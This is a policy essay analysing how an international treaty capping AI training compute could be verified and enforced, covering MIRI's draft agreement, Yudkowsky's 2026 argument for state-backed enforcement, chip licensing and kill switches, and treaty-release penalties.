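Better algorithms would make a cap on training compute harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The hardware for it, which today needs a site large enough to stand out in satellite images, would then fit in one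 or two shipping containers.

MIRI wants to ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because the chip limits would not stay effective without such a ban. This is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, but it acknowledges that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach.

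### The dispute of April 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once inspectors have found a violation. A debate in April 2026 addressed what governments would do next. It began after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, condemned the attack and argued that private violence could not stop AI because other people and companies would carry on the work. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) called for an international ban backed by state force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He argued that people can live with such force because they know how to avoid it.

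His hardest example is North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear weapons. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want the United States and China to threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk.

Yudkowsky wants governments to make this threat in plain words, because wars have started when one side misread the other. He cites a view that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language in 1939 as a sign that it would not fight for Poland, and that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait is the better example, since the United States had given no clear warning. Britain, by contrast, had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and signed an alliance in August, and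 Hitler invaded a week later. Plain words can correct a misunderstanding, but an opponent who understands a threat may still not believe it.

One critic agreed with Yudkowsky that private violence would fail but thought a treaty would fail too. The critic argued that powerful states ignore international law when it suits them, and that the likely enforcers tend to make the strongest possible threat and then settle for a partial retreat they can call a success. AI also gives states more reason to cheat than nuclear weapons did, because the first to build superintelligence might win outright and escape retaliation.

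#### Whether the enforcers would act

The enforcers' record is more mixed than the critic suggests. The United States held back in Syria in 2013, but it invaded Iraq and bombed Iran. However, none of the countries it attacked over weapons programmes had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas North Korea already had them in Yudkowsky's example. The critic's argument is therefore strongest for nuclear-armed countries, which include the United States and China, the two whose compliance with the treaty matters most.

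The doubt that a compute treaty could be enforced is weaker for countries without much power of their own. Past enforcers usually faced a divided Security Council, with Russia protecting Syria, and Russia and China shielding Iran. A treaty led jointly by the United States and China would begin with the two most important governments on the same side. They could also cut off a third country's supply of chips, which is cheaper and safer than bombing the country.

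The critic also cited Ukraine, which gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and which Russia later invaded. This is evidence that a country cannot rely on promises made in exchange for giving up a powerful technology, and China or the United States might well remember it when asked to hand over chips. But it is not an example of an enforcer failing to carry out a threat, because the United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine.

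#### Whether a partly enforced treaty helps

Defenders of the treaty replied that even weak enforcement can slow a violator down. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the full 21 years overstates that treaty's effect, because nobody knows how fast North Korea would have moved without it. The best evidence of a delay is the eight-year freeze on plutonium production, which took threats and a promise of reactors.

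An eight-year delay could still be valuable in AI, depending on what governments and researchers do with it. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

Critics' most serious objection is that a flawed treaty would stop careful developers but not cheats. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after the convention banning such weapons took effect in 1975. But that convention had no inspections, and when the United States publicly raised suspicions in 1980 after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union blamed bad meat and faced no serious penalty. Because cheating was unlikely to be detected or punished, the case is weak evidence about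 how a treaty that tracks chips would work.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a cheating country's advantage would depend on how much compute it could hide. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China hid 10,000 of them and submitted the rest to inspection, it would be training with 0.5% of its compute. Secret research could make up the difference, but that would take almost five years at the recent worldwide rate of progress, and a small secret team would probably be slower. China would gain on an American industry that had stopped completely, but it would progress far more slowly than it would without a treaty.

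The treaty would slow AI development, as its defenders argue, but the critic is right that it could weaken a government's position relative to its rival. A government would accept that trade if it feared superintelligence itself more than losing to its rival, and reject it otherwise.

#### Whether belief would change behaviour

The defenders also argue that states would act very differently if they believed AI could kill everyone. By the earlier calculation for sabotage, a government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as war should accept ten times as much risk of war as one that thinks it would be a tenth as bad. Yudkowsky's threat is therefore credible if the government making it shares his fears, but hardly credible otherwise.

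This answer depends on governments agreeing about the danger, which is the hardest part. The critic doubts that they ever will, and expects any decisive evidence to arrive too late. Yudkowsky points to the hundreds of scientists and public figures who have called AI an extinction risk, but many others disagree. Even a shared belief might not be enough, because each government would have to know that the other held it. American leaders could be privately terrified and still doubt that Chinese leaders were.

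MIRI suggests building up to the agreement in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about their systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. The ban on large runs would come later. The early stages would help each government judge the other's honesty and how seriously it takes small promises. They would reveal very little about either government's willingness to enforce the agreement, because they carry no penalty for a missed notice or a false disclosure.

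### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware could automate some of the decision to punish. MIRI leaves the strongest versions out of its draft text but describes two in its notes. With a mutual kill switch, the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's large clusters. With shared licensing, every new chip would contain a lock that let it work only while several countries approved.

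Punishing a violation with a kill switch would be less dangerous than launching a missile strike, so a violator has more reason to expect it. But an official would still have to decide to use the switch, knowing that the other side could retaliate with its own. Each country would also be giving a rival the power to cripple part of its economy in a dispute unrelated to AI.

Licensing is the stronger commitment device because the penalty applies by default. Licences can expire every month, and if the other countries do nothing, chip shipments stop. The snapback of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal also took effect if other countries did nothing, but governments had to trigger it first and could use it only once.

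It is difficult to decide how many countries must approve. Suppose a country needs licences from all five of its partners, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of refusing for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if the country obeys every rule, it has almost a 10% chance per year of losing its chips. If any three approvals are enough, the chance falls below one in 10,000, but a violator then has to win over only three partners.

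Licences would restrain the United States and China only if each needed the other's approval, and each could then withhold approval to extract concessions. Both governments have used suspended export rules as bargaining chips, so each would have reason to expect the other to use licences in the same way.

A country could also cheat between licence renewals. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 10^27 operations in 30 days, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Even a one-day licence would allow 3 × 10^25. Limiting licences by operations instead of days would help, but a million chips also need a huge number of operations to run existing models legitimately. Inspectors would therefore still have to check what the chips were doing, or engineers would have to limit the connections between the chips so that they could not train a large model together.

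Today's chips cannot do any of this reliably against a determined government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on 2024 estimates by Aarne and colleagues that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Those estimates assume that a state caught tampering would face serious consequences. The mechanisms therefore still depend on a credible response to violations, which they were supposed to make unnecessary.

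Hardware safeguards such as seals help whoever has to respond to a violation, because a broken seal is easier to prove than a forbidden training run and inspectors can discover it before the violator has trained anything. But proof and early warning do not guarantee a response. North Korea openly removed the IAEA's seals in December 2002 and went on to build a bomb.

A state might also make its own chips without locks. The draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. A state is more likely to refuse openly. If China announced that its factories would stop fitting the locks, the other parties would have to choose between sanctions, force and doing nothing.

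Withdrawal raises the same problem. A party could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A state that left to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Licensing would help, since the other parties could stop approving that state's chips as soon as it broke the exit terms. MIRI also suggests putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. But a host country might refuse because it wanted to keep the business.

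### Agreements that release the other parties

Arms-control treaties have often relied on a simpler threat, that if one party breaks its limits or blocks verification, the others will stop observing theirs. The enforcer usually wants to carry out this threat, so r can be high without any commitment device. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019. This response was credible partly because many American officials also wanted missiles the treaty banned, to counter China's, but it did not make Russia give up its missile.

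The threat to end a treaty can deter cheating if the potential violator prefers the treaty to having none. This holds even if, as Iklé objected, a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than without a treaty. Let the gain from undetected cheating be 1, and let b be how much worse an open race would be for the violator than continued restraint. If the others always respond to a detected violation by racing, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 1/(1 + b).

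| How much worse the race is than the treaty (b) | Detection needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |

If the penalty for cheating is that the other parties are released from the treaty, fairly modest inspections will deter a government that thinks a race could end in disaster, but no amount of detection will deter one that expects to win the race. The penalty therefore works best on governments that already accept the danger, which are also the least likely to cheat.

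Releasing the other countries from their obligations when one breaks the treaty would defeat the purpose of MIRI's draft. If one country secretly worked towards superintelligence, release would turn one dangerous project into several. The draft instead requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, while everyone else remains bound. Release suits a treaty that aims only to slow competition or to cap it at a level where one more violation would not be fatal.

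A treaty that dissolves whenever verification fails would be fragile. If each of ten parties had a 2% chance per year of failing an inspection for innocent reasons, the treaty would have an 18% chance of ending each year. Releasing the other parties from only some of their obligations would be safer. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a party build beyond its limits if an outsider's new warships threatened it, and let the other parties build in proportion. Similarly, if inspectors could not account for 5,000 H100s in one country, a compute treaty could let each of the other parties operate 5,000 more until the missing chips were found.

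This would restore the balance without ending the treaty, but it would leave the violator no worse off than if it had complied. The other parties could add a penalty by refusing to sell it new chips. That threat is much more credible than the threat of an air strike, although the chipmakers would lobby against it.
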